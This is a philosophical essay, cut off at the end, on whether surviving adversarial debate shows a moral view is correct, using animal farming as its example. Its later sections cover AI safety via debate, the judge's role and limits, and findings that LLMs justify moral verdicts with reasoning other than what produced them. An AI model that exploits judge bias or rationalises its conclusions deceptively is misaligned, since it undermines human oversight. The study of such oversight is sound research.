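# Does surviving adversarial debate show that a moral view is correct?

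## The question, with one example

Adversarial debate is an exchange in which each side tries to defeat the other's position before a judge or an audience. Courts use it to settle cases, and philosophers use it to test theories. Some moral views still have supporters after able critics with quite different outlooks have raised every objection they can think of. That might be a sign that the view is correct, or only that it has good advocates. We can't look up the right answer to a moral question as we could in arithmetic, so we have to argue on other grounds about whether surviving debate is evidence of correctness.

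### A claim with able defenders and able critics

One example of a moral view is the claim "It is wrong to raise animals for food when other food is available." The last clause is needed because the usual arguments don't apply to people who have nothing else to eat, as Doggett (2025) points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Vegetarianism*. The claim is about farming, not eating, so someone could accept it and still think that buying one burger changes nothing on any farm.

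The simplest argument for the claim starts from the suffering that industrial farms cause animals. According to Doggett, no one in the contemporary literature who accepts that animals can feel denies this suffering. But the claim also covers gentler farms, and for those the argument has to be about killing. Rachels (2011), in *Vegetarianism*, argues that because people are unsure which creatures have a right to life, they should not kill animals for food, even humanely.

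One objection is that animals lack moral status, so that hurting or killing them is not wrong in itself. Peter Carruthers and Timothy Hsiao have both defended this, while allowing that cruelty to animals might be wrong when it leads to harm to people. Defenders of the claim reply that there would then be nothing wrong with beating a pet to death so long as no human was the worse for it, which is hard to believe. They add that the objector has to explain why humans with very limited mental lives have a status that pigs lack. (Carruthers has written on that problem at some length, so the exchange does not stop there.)

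Another objection is that even if animals matter, farming is a fair deal for them. They die early, but they get food, protection from predators, and a life they would not otherwise have. A variant adds that each slaughtered flock makes room for a new one, so total well-being stays the same. The reply is that the same reasoning would justify breeding people for their kidneys, since they too would not otherwise have lived and other happy people would replace them. Anyone who finds that monstrous but accepts the argument for farming chickens needs to explain how the two cases differ.

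The objector can answer that people have a moral status that chickens lack. But this repeats the earlier claim about moral status, so the organ-farm reply is only as strong as the replies about pets and about humans with limited minds. In many places in this dispute, an argument that looks decisive depends on another that is still unsettled.

Neither side is a fringe. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 show 48% of 1,764 responding philosophers accepting or leaning towards the view that people may eat both meat and other animal products. Another 26% would allow the other products but not meat, and 18% would allow neither. (The question was about eating, and respondents could endorse more than one answer.)

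### What "it survived" can mean

Suppose the claim about farming goes through a long public debate, and someone who attended reports that the claim survived. That report is ambiguous in at least four ways.

Surviving debate might mean that no critic produced an argument showing the claim to be false. Whether that is so depends on the arguments, regardless of what anyone in the audience believes. But surviving in this sense does little to set a moral view apart, because the opposite view has usually survived too. Nobody has refuted the view that eating meat is wrong or the view that it is permissible, and they cannot both be correct.

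Surviving debate might also mean that the judge still accepts the claim. The judge is the person, group or machine that decides who won. A panel of cattle ranchers and a panel of animal-shelter volunteers could hear the same speeches and reach different verdicts.

Or perhaps only the person who held the claim at the start still believes it, which is easy to achieve. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, discusses the philosopher Killoren's claim that many supporters of slavery went on finding it acceptable even though they had the same facts as its opponents and did not contradict themselves. Sherman doubts some of this history, since widespread falsehoods about race helped sustain slavery. Still, people plainly can hold on to a belief through any amount of argument.

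The report could also mean that the critics came to accept the claim. This is much harder to achieve, since they were trying to refute it. But it shows only what they now accept, and critics sometimes give in because they are tired or outnumbered.

Three of these readings involve acceptance, but by different people, so the word "survival" is of little use unless we say who accepts the position. In the sense worth asking about, a position survives when a stated judge or group still accepts it after critics have made their objections, not merely when no one has refuted it.

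### Correct, justified, defensible, persuasive

A moral view is correct if what it claims is true. A person is justified in holding it if they have good reasons for it. Moral knowledge requires both, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* defines it, roughly, as justified true moral belief. Suppose that raising animals for food really is wrong, and that Ann believes this because a fortune teller told her. Her view is correct, but she has no justification for it. Klenk's *Change in Moral View* describes a friend who does have reasons. The friend knows that animals feel pain, has the intuition that harming sentient beings is wrong, and finds Peter Singer's arguments for animal liberation sound. These would still be reasons even if the friend's conclusion turned out to be mistaken.

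A belief is defensible when its holder can answer objections to it. A farmhand who has watched pigs for thirty years may have excellent grounds for thinking that they suffer in crates, but have no answer when a barrister asks for a definition of suffering. The farmhand's belief is justified, even though the farmhand cannot defend it. A belief can also be defensible without being justified. Klenk imagines someone who enjoys steak and comes up with a rationalisation for continuing to eat it. That rationalisation could be clever enough to stand up to questioning.

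Persuasion is also different from surviving debate. A film of a slaughterhouse, with the right music, can turn an audience against farming without offering any argument, but its admirers may have no answer when asked what it shows about a farm where the animals die painlessly. A careful answer to the organ-farm problem might withstand every question and still bore the audience.

A debate puts persuasion on display, and to some extent defensibility. The hope is that these carry information about correctness.

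### Why there is nothing to check against

Ground truth is an answer that doesn't depend on the debate, so people can check the debate's verdict against it. Suppose two skilled speakers argue over whether 8,051 is a prime number, and the one who says it is wins over the audience. Anyone can show that the audience is wrong by multiplying 83 by 97, which gives 8,051. Harder mathematics takes longer to check, but both sides accept the rules for what counts as a proof, and a third party or a computer can check each step.

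The philosopher Sarah McGrath, whose argument Sherman examines, holds that ethics has no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who is getting things right. She grants that there could be moral experts, but argues that nobody is in a position to identify them.

The facts about animals can't settle the farming claim alone, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the claim. *Moral Epistemology* gives a parallel example in which two people agree that capital punishment has no general deterrent value but dispute whether it is ever justified, because one of them thinks it fits certain crimes whatever its effects. Applying a moral theory may not settle the claim either. Utilitarians all want to maximise happiness, but Doggett's survey reports that they have variously concluded that industrial farming, free-range farming or no animal farming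 at all does so. One would also first have to settle whether utilitarianism is correct. Majority opinion is no more reliable as a test. Sherman suggests that most people in the world oppose same-sex marriage, but doesn't think this settles the matter.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* compares two cases of deferring to an expert. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert said so, and no one objects. John believes that eating meat is permissible because Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, said so, and that seems suspicious. Philosophers disagree about why. One difference is that Luc could check the geographer's claim against a map, but John has no similar way to check Stephanie's.

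There may still be a correct answer. An exact number of people were asleep in Tartu at midnight on a given night in 1500, though nobody will ever know it. Moral realists, who hold that moral claims are true or false independently of what anyone thinks or would think, can similarly say that the farming claim is true or false even if nobody ever finds out which. In the PhilPapers survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty in ethics, though, because everyone agrees on what counting the sleepers would have involved but not on what it would mean to observe that a farm is wrong.

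Even where nobody can identify experts, there may be a partial check. Sherman replies to McGrath that people can sometimes see which side is more likely to be mistaken, because it depends on false information or has an obvious bias. Abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was biasing their opponents' judgment, and McGrath came to accept this. In the farming dispute, one might be more wary of someone whose income depends on selling pigs, or on donations to a pig sanctuary. Such an interest affects how far to trust the speaker, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is correct.

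### Debates between machines

The missing check is now a practical problem for people who build large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, which can write and judge arguments. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to judge answers that are too hard for people to assess directly: two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human decides between them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts this among the primary approaches to supervising advanced systems, but also observes that many of the tasks people care about are subjective or fuzzy. Most experiments use questions with known correct answers. For example, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies and had copies of one LLM defend each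 side. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after. Nobody could calculate such a percentage for the farming claim. Researchers have still run debates on questions of that kind. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) started with 300 subjective questions, including moral dilemmas. The hope that argument improves moral judgment goes back to early work on debate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", which assumes that reflection does correct them.

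One response is to measure how well a moral view can be defended rather than whether it is correct. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) takes this approach because moral decisions "cannot be checked against an answer key". The researchers gave nine LLMs 200 dilemmas in which no action is clearly preferable. A judge model identified the type of argument in each answer and asked the LLM the critical questions that type invites, such as whether the action would really serve the value the argument appeals to. Two judge models then scored the replies. They recorded a failure on at least one criterion in only 18.2% of cases, and a defence based on consequences could score as well as one based on duties. The test measures only how well a verdict is defended, since good defences of opposite verdicts would both pass. The results are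 also some evidence of rationalisation like the steak-eater's. The researchers could score the prior reasoning of eight models. Each of these, on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, justified its verdict with a different type of argument from the one it had used to reach it.

### The rival answers

Klenk defines evidence in the usual way, as anything that makes it more probable that something is the case. So does surviving adversarial debate make the farming claim more likely to be correct, and if so, by how much?

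One argument for treating survival as strong evidence is that the critics differ. A Kantian, a farmer and an economist look for mistakes in different places, so one of them ought to have found any fatal flaw in the claim by now. This argument works only if such critics can detect moral flaws as well as logical ones.

It may be safer to call surviving debate weak evidence that a moral view is correct. Critics catch contradictions and false factual premises, so debate removes some bad views, but it leaves many others, including views that contradict each other. If the critics remain unconvinced, their disagreement may also be evidence against the view. According to the conciliatory position in philosophy, learning that a thoughtful person disagrees should make one less confident, though the steadfast position allows one to stay as confident as before.

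A sceptic will say that surviving debate is no evidence that a moral view is correct. *Moral Skepticism* (2014) gives familiar reasons to suspect that people's moral views reflect private interest, culture or even biology more than recognition of independent moral facts. *Moral Epistemology* outlines an evolutionary version, in which human morals are adaptations for survival and reproduction and have nothing to do with moral truth. If that is right, adding critics does not help, because a thousand people who have all inherited the same indifference to pigs can argue for a century without any of them noticing it.

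The remaining answer is constructivist. Constructivists hold that what suitable agents would accept under a suitable procedure determines what is morally true, so surviving the right kind of criticism could be part of what makes a view correct, rather than evidence that it is. Jürgen Habermas and T. M. Scanlon, whom Henselmans and colleagues cite, both make justifiability to other people central to whether a norm is legitimate. The farming claim is an awkward case for this view because the chickens and pigs have the most at stake but cannot raise an objection. Somebody has to decide whether anyone speaks for them before the debate can start.

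## How much surviving criticism should raise confidence

### Trust, corroboration and severe tests

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for trusting beliefs that have faced criticism in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). Every age, he notes, has held opinions that later ages found absurd, so feeling certain of an opinion does not guarantee that it is true. But people can correct their mistakes through experience and through discussion of what the experience shows. Someone can therefore rely on a judgment only while others remain free to correct it. Our best-supported beliefs, Mill says, have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Even Newton's physics, he argues, would deserve less confidence if the authorities forbade people to question it.

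This is a good reason to distrust a belief that someone has shielded from criticism. It is less clear how much surviving criticism should raise our confidence in a belief. Mill claimed fairly little. When critics try to refute a belief and fail, he wrote, "we are far enough from certainty still", though we have done the best we can and may act on the belief. The belief might even be more likely false than true. A doctor with four possible diagnoses may reasonably treat her patient for the one that best withstood her colleagues' questions, and still think it is probably wrong.

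The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, denied that passing tests makes a theory probable. He called a theory that has stood up to severe tests "corroborated", a term that describes its performance so far. A theory is not corroborated merely because it hasn't failed, since anyone can invent any number of theories that fit the accepted observations. The severity of the tests also matters more than their number. Although far more observations support "All crows are black", Popper thought it less well corroborated than Robert Millikan's figure for the charge on the electron. A palmist's predictions are not corroborated at all, because they are too vague to fail.

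Popper distinguished corroboration from probability because a claim with more content can be false in more ways, so someone who cared only about probability would do best to claim almost nothing. For example, "It is wrong to raise animals for food when other food is available" implies that it is wrong to raise pigs on industrial farms when other food is available. The narrower claim is at least as probable, since it is true whenever the broader one is. But the broader claim faces many more objections, including all the ones about humane farms, so surviving them would corroborate it more.

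Moral claims face a weaker test than the one Popper had in mind. He wanted theories to risk conflict with observations that people accept. The closest equivalent to an observation in ethics is a judgment about a case, such as that breeding people for their kidneys is monstrous, and a determined defender of a theory can reject the judgment and keep the theory.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, takes the idea of severity from Popper but thinks he never explained it adequately. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) includes her objection that it is not enough for critics to try sincerely to find flaws. Sincere critics may still be bad at finding them. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she requires that the test would probably have found a flaw in the claim if there had been one. If the test had little or no chance of finding one, she calls the result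 "bad evidence, no test". In one of her examples, she weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip. All three show a gain of at least four pounds, and all three correctly register three one-pound books when she picks them up, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were all wrong about her weight.

Mayo can trust the scales because she can check them against books whose weight she knows. Nobody has an agreed set of hard moral questions with known answers that could be used to check a debate in the same way.

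Mayo also distinguishes being well tested from being probable. Physicists considered the Higgs particle probable long before they had properly tested for it. Similarly, hardly anyone has seriously debated "It is wrong to torture children for fun", but it is far more credible than the claim about farming.

### The calculation

Neither Popper nor Mayo would measure the worth of a test by how probable it makes a claim. But there is a standard rule for how far a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. It uses odds, meaning the chance that a claim is correct divided by the chance that it is not:

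posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a view is correct before hearing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. When the evidence is that the view survived debate, the likelihood ratio is the chance of survival if the view is correct, divided by the chance of survival if it is not.

Suppose Ben thinks the farming claim is 50% likely to be correct, or odds of 1 to 1, and then hears that it survived a debate. If correct views survive with probability 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 9. Ben's odds become 9 to 1, so he should be 90% confident. If incorrect views survive with probability 0.6, the ratio is only 1.5 and his confidence should rise to 60%. If they survive with probability 0.85, it should rise to only about 51%. If a hundred correct claims and a hundred incorrect ones went through that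 last kind of debate, 90 of the correct ones and 85 of the incorrect ones would survive, so a survivor picked at random would have a 90 in 175 chance of being correct.

The same rule gives Ben's confidence if the claim fails:

| Survival rate if correct | Survival rate if not correct | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if the claim survives | Confidence if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% | 10% |
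| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% | 40% |

Even if nearly every view survives a debate, a view's failure can be informative. Henselmans and colleagues, who tested how well LLMs could defend their moral verdicts, describe their test as a minimal filter of this sort. A defence that contradicts itself fails even if it is eloquent, and all 144 self-contradictory defences in their data failed to meet the overall standard.

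The figure of 0.9 allows for correct views that lose the debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) raises the worry that some true statements have no compelling argument for them, and the more serious worry that some false statements have one. If incorrect views survived more often than correct ones, perhaps because they flattered the judge, the likelihood ratio would be below 1 and survival would count against a view.

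The result also depends on how confident Ben was before the debate. Fifty percent may be a reasonable starting point for a yes-or-no question about farming, but not for a complete moral theory with many rivals. If there are a hundred theories, exactly one is correct, and Ben has no favourite, he should start with 1% confidence in each. Even if a theory survives the most discriminating debate in the table, his confidence in it should rise to only about 8%, because roughly ten of the 99 incorrect theories would survive too.

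### How incorrect views survive

An incorrect view can survive because it has a better speaker on its side. Carneades led Plato's Academy in the second century BCE, and according to an ancient account quoted in Buckingham's *Sounds Plausible*, every opinion he held was victorious because his opponents were less powerful speakers. Skill also helps correct views, but it can raise their chance of surviving by less because that chance is already higher. Suppose that with average speakers, correct views survive with probability 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability 0.3. A view's survival would then raise Ben's confidence in it from 50% to 75%. If a brilliant defender raises those probabilities to 0.95 and 0.8, survival raises his confidence only to 54%.

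Vague wording can also help a moral view survive criticism. *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel 2005) calls a slightly ambiguous statement a "Troll's Truism" if it makes an exciting falsehood seem plausible because it can also be read as a trivial truth. "Eating meat is natural" could be an example. No critic will refute it if it means that people can digest meat and have always eaten it, but it could also mean that eating meat is therefore permissible, which needs a separate argument.

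Shackel also introduced the term "motte and bailey". In a medieval castle, the motte was a stone tower on a mound, safe but dank, and the bailey was the pleasant land around it, protected only by something like a ditch. People lived in the bailey, withdrew to the tower under heavy attack, and returned when the attackers gave up. Shackel accused postmodernist writers of making an exciting claim, retreating to a dull one when a critic presses them, and returning to the exciting one when the critic has gone.

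Someone defending the farming claim could do the same. When asked about a smallholding where the hens live well and die painlessly, she says she only meant that it is wrong to make animals suffer for no good reason. Almost everybody agrees with that, so the objection no longer applies, but the next day she tells people that no farm should keep hens. Her opponent could do it too. He defends raising animals for food in general, but when somebody mentions crates, he says he was only talking about animals that have good lives. In both cases, the claim that survived was narrower than the original.

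A defender who gives up her broad claim for good has learned something from her critics, so retreating isn't always a trick. A broad claim can also be true even if its defender retreated from an objection, so Shackel's statement that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte and bailey is "invariably fatal" seems too strong. It can also be hard to tell an honest concession from an evasion. Henselmans and colleagues found that LLMs under questioning tended to qualify their verdicts rather than switch to different ones. Their scoring recorded that a claim had narrowed, but whether the narrowing was justified is itself a moral question. A judge can at least write the claim down before the debate and check at the end whether it still stands as worded.

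Critics may be too weak to find a flaw. Mill thought it was not enough to hear objections from one's own teachers, who present them alongside the replies. He wanted them from people who believe them and "do their very utmost for them". Some evidence about weak critics comes from debates between AI models on questions with known answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critics' mistakes were more often endorsements of a wrong answer than invented objections to a right one. One set of questions consisted of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. In at least 89% of the cases where the judge wrongly accepted an answer to these, it had adopted the proposer's rule and gone through the proposer's examples without checking the rule on the grid that mattered. A critic who tests the farming claim only on the industrial farms that its defender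 describes makes much the same mistake. (Bringing in more critics may not help if they all share it.)

Finally, someone may choose which debates to report after seeing the results. Mayo illustrates this with a Texan who fires at a barn, paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes, and passes for a marksman. Suppose again that correct views survive a single debate with probability 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability 0.3. An animal charity holds five independent debates on the farming claim and publicises one that it survived. An incorrect claim has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, of surviving at least one of the five, and a correct claim is almost certain to. If Ben thinks there was only one debate, he will raise his confidence from 50% to 75%. If he knows how the charity chose which debate to publicise, he should raise it only to about 55%.

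Mayo (2025) objects to using likelihood ratios as tests because they can ignore how people gathered the data, for instance whether they kept going until they got a result they liked. The charity calculation avoids part of this problem because it uses the chance that the whole process, including the choice of what to publish, would produce a report of survival. But Mayo also thinks that a rule for when to stop holding debates can matter even if the organisers publish every result.

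### Defending the opposite view

Mill argued that even if no one can refute a person's reasons for an opinion, that person has no ground for preferring it if they are "equally unable to refute the reasons on the opposite side". They ought to suspend judgment instead. Mathematics was an exception, he thought, because all the argument there is on one side. He estimated that in morals and politics, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering whatever seems to favour a different one.

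This suggests testing the view with a second debate in which someone defends the opposite view, with equally good speakers on each side and a similar judge who has not heard the first debate. The opposite of the farming claim is that it is not wrong to raise animals for food when other food is available. If exactly one of these views is correct, and they survive equally often over many such debates, then correct and incorrect views survive equally often on this question. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so survival favours neither view. We can work this out without knowing which view is correct.

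The test is useful even with one debate on each side. Suppose that, whichever side is correct, the correct view survives with probability 0.9, the incorrect one survives with probability 0.1, and the two results are independent. If Ben starts out 50% confident in the farming claim, learning that it survived raises his confidence to 90%. Learning that its denial also survived returns him to 50%, because the first result multiplies his odds by nine and the second divides them by nine. He should also doubt the assumed survival rates, since they imply that both sides will survive only 9% of the time. If incorrect views survived with probability 0.85, both sides would survive 76.5% of the time.

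If the claim survives debate and its denial fails, Ben learns more than he would from the first result alone. Suppose true claims survive 90% of the time and false ones 60%. If Ben starts at 50% confidence, the claim's survival raises it to 60%, but the two results together raise it to 86%.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tradition has it that Carneades lectured in Rome in defence of justice one day and argued the next that justice is a form of folly. This was something like a two-sided test, because the same man gave both speeches and a difference in skill could not explain a difference in how persuasive they were. A Roman who found both convincing would have learned much more about Carneades's skill as a speaker than about justice.

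Mayo describes how the philosopher C. S. Peirce applied similar reasoning to a scientific claim. A Dr Playfair had found a formula relating the specific gravities of elements to their atomic weights. Peirce paired each element's specific gravity with the atomic weight of some other element, and got about as many matches as Playfair had. The formula might still have been true, but Playfair's method would have turned up that many matches anyway.

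A difference in survival rates is harder to interpret than a tie. If the farming claim survived more often than its denial, the reason could be that it is correct, that it is easier to explain, or that the judges are fond of animals. The test should also set a view against its denial rather than its most extreme rival, because, as Mill observed, conflicting doctrines are often each partly true. "All animal farming is wrong" and "No animal farming is wrong" might both survive because each is right about some farms.

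Philosophers have carried out a very rough version of this test on the farming claim. In the PhilPapers survey, many respondents thought eating meat was permissible, and many thought it wasn't. But nobody made sure that the two sides had equally skilled defenders, and many of the respondents may never have heard the organ-farm argument. If Ben knows only that some philosophers still support the farming claim, he should barely change his mind, because others still deny it.

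The two-sided test shows only that survival gives him no reason to prefer a side, so he may still read the arguments and find one side better. In *Higher-Order Defeat in Realist Moral Epistemology*, Barnett accepts, with some exceptions, the principle that evidence of evidence is evidence. If a reliable mathematician tells you that a theorem has a sound proof, you have a reason to believe the theorem even if you have not seen the proof. Barnett adds that such support generally gets weaker with each step away from the original evidence. Similarly, hearing that the farming claim survived may be a reason to think that its defenders have good answers to the objections, but this usually supports the claim less than having the answers does. Someone who has already worked through those answers should be careful not to count them again when considering the claim's survival.

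### If nobody knows the survival rates

All the survival rates so far are invented. Measuring how often incorrect moral views survive seems to require a set of moral views known to be incorrect, and people who could agree on such a set for difficult questions would have little need for the debates. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* raises a related objection in statistics. Mayo's definition of severity depends on how probable a result would be if the hypothesis were false, but the tests she had explained up to that point gave the probability of a result if the hypothesis were true. Figures borrowed from mathematics may not help either, because they may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* points out.

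Ben may still be able to compare two procedures without knowing the rates for either. Suppose they are the same except that one holds the defender to wording she chose in advance, while the other lets her reword her claim whenever she gets into difficulty. Rewording helps any view in difficulty, and incorrect views are presumably in difficulty more often. If correct views already survive 90% of the time without rewording, their survival rate can rise to at most 100%, which is a proportional increase of one ninth. If the rate for incorrect views rises by a larger proportion, the likelihood ratio falls. So Ben has reason to be less impressed when a view survives with the help of rewording, though he can't say how much less.

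Ben can sometimes also set an upper limit on the likelihood ratio. No survival rate can be higher than 1, so the ratio can't be higher than 1 divided by the survival rate for incorrect views. If a view and its denial both survive in 60 out of 100 paired debates, an incorrect view has survived at least 60 times, because one of the two must be incorrect. If Ben takes 0.6 as the lowest plausible survival rate for incorrect views in debates like these, the ratio is at most about 1.7, and one survival could raise his confidence from 50% to at most about 63%. There are other ways to estimate the rates, but this one doesn't require knowing which view is correct.

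A sceptic will not accept the comparison about rewording, because it assumes that incorrect moral views run into more difficulty than correct ones. That assumption may be false if all the critics inherited the same indifference to pigs. The upper limit also can show only that survival is weak evidence, not that it is strong evidence. A panel of cattle ranchers might hear a hundred paired debates on the farming claim, and reject the claim and accept its denial every time. The two views would never survive together, so this method would set no useful limit on the likelihood ratio. But the ranchers might have voted the same way without listening to the debates, so the denial's survival could still be weak evidence that it is correct.

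## What a debate game works out, and what it takes from its judge

Ranchers who vote without listening are an extreme case, but even a judge who follows every word contributes something to a debate. Computer scientists who study debates between AI systems have learned a good deal about what the judge contributes. Many of their theorems assume that the debaters play perfectly, so the theorems show how much a debate could establish if neither side ever missed a good argument.

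### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, perhaps after being told to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy on the other. Unlike barristers, the debaters choose what to argue for, and they may give the same answer.

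One of the paper's examples is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

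The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might find out, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, Alice does best to give the true answer at the start, because Bob would expose a false one. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out where the claim holds. For moral questions, the claim requires a judge who can recognise a false moral statement once someone has pointed it out.

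### One line of argument for a whole tree

Nobody could listen to every possible argument about farming. If speakers chose between only two statements at each turn, a debate of 100 statements could go in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different ways. These possibilities form a tree, and an actual debate follows one path through it.

That path can still be evidence about the rest of the tree if both debaters are strong. Bob wants to win, so he attacks Alice's case at its weakest point, and if that attack fails, his other attacks would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess a single move in a game of Go can learn something about two professionals from the final score. If Bob is a poor critic, the debate shows only that one attack failed.

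A judge can settle a question that is much too big to work through, such as how many primes there are below a million. Suppose Alice says 78,499. The true figure is 78,498, and she has wrongly included 8,051. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice divides it again, and after about twenty rounds only 8,051 remains. The judge, who has so far only checked additions, finds that it isn't prime, and Bob wins. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no way to win.

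In general, if H is the judge and q is the question, Alice can be sure of winning when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = accept

In words, there is a statement x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a further statement x₂, and so on, after which H accepts her answer.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They prove that for any problem in the class PSPACE, we can choose a judge of this kind such that perfect play always gives the right answer. PSPACE consists of the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can search the whole tree of possible debates within this limit because it has to store only the path it is on, even though there may be 10³⁰ paths.

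The judge doesn't need to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of the exchange. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. The outcome of a huge argument can therefore depend on a few small things that the judge has to get right.

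No real debater plays perfectly, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity results only analogies. But even as an analogy, the theorem requires someone to choose a judge suited to the problem, and this is a serious limitation in ethics. Choosing a judge is easy for counting primes, because everyone agrees how to check whether a number is prime. Choosing one for the farming claim would require knowing which judges answer the last question in the debate correctly.

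### Two judges and one tree

A moral debate ends with a base judgment, a verdict that the judge gives without further argument to support it. Suppose Alice defends the farming claim and Bob denies it. Each makes one statement, and then the judge answers one question. They hold the debate twice, once with Ruth as judge and once with Carl. The table shows every path the debate can take.

| Alice's argument | Bob's reply | Question left for the judge | Ruth | Carl |
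|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms make animals suffer | Some farms don't | Does suffering on some farms make the others wrong? | No (Bob wins) | No (Bob wins) |
| Farms kill animals that could have gone on living | Animals have no moral status | Is it all right to beat a dog to death if no human is the worse for it? | No (Alice wins) | No (Alice wins) |
| Farms kill animals that could have gone on living | They would never have lived without farming | Is it all right to breed people for their kidneys? | No (Alice wins) | No (Alice wins) |
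| Farms kill animals that could have gone on living | A hen has no plans for an early death to ruin | Is it all right to kill her painlessly, then? | No (Alice wins) | Yes (Bob wins) |

Alice should argue about killing if Ruth is the judge, because none of Bob's replies to that argument works on Ruth. If Carl is the judge, Bob has a good reply to each of Alice's arguments, so he wins whatever she says. Nobody makes a mistake in either debate, and Ruth and Carl may agree on every fact about farms. Yet the claim survives when Ruth judges and fails when Carl does, and the two verdicts can't both be right.

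In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) define debate so that its outcome depends on the judge. For every question, each judge of the kind they study determines the one answer that perfect play will reach. In their model, the debaters don't know at first which judge they face, and they learn from its verdicts which answers that judge supports.

Some differences between judges don't affect who can win. If Carl shared Ruth's view of the hen, and they disagreed only about whether suffering on some farms makes the other farms wrong, Alice could still win with either of them as judge by talking about killing.

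A longer debate before Carl would replace one base judgment with others. Alice could ask him about a newborn baby, who has no plans either. If that changes his mind about the hen, his answer wasn't an endpoint and the tree needs another branch. But Bob could reply that the baby will have plans one day, and Carl might find that convincing. People who had heard every argument might agree on all the base judgments, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

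Irving and colleagues say that a useful debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is impossible "if the coin is never revealed". They are discussing questions too large to show to the judge, such as one about an enormous photograph, where the debaters reveal small parts of it as they go. This works only if a debater can't fake the part that the judge sees. In a debate about farming, Alice can reveal some of the facts, for instance by showing a film of a shed or a vet's records. It is much less clear what she could show Carl to establish that killing the hen is wrong. A moral realist might say that Ruth's reaction to the case is a glimpse of the moral truth, though perhaps an unclear one. A sceptic will say that she is only reporting how her parents brought her up. The game can't be used to settle which of them is right, because it starts from her reaction in either case.

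### Judges who make mistakes

The paper describes the judge in its PSPACE theorem as "limited but free of error". People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues worry about moral questions in particular, and ask whether people could be argued out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with.

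They suggest several remedies, including training judges and taking a majority vote among several of them. A vote helps if the judges make different mistakes, but not if they are all ranchers with the same bias. In the paper's small experiment, the judge was a program trained on correctly labelled images of handwritten digits. When it received only six pixels of a digit, debate raised its accuracy from 59% to 89%. Nobody could train a judge for the farming claim this way, because nobody has the correct labels.

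A few mistakes by the judge can lead the debaters to make many more. Lechner and colleagues consider debaters who learn from a series of verdicts. On some problems, debaters who would make only d mistakes with a perfect judge will make a number proportional to d × k if the judge gets k debates wrong. In more familiar kinds of machine learning, the share of wrong predictions can eventually fall to about the share of wrong feedback, but with debate it may never fall that far.

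### When telling the truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, assume an almost ideal judge and work out when the true answer wins. In their simplest model, the world is a long list of facts, the answer to the question depends on some of them, and each statement reveals one. Lying about a fact doesn't help a debater, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for what the world might be like and updates them correctly, but will hear only N facts from each side.

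If the answer depends on at most N facts, an honest debater can reveal them all and win. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

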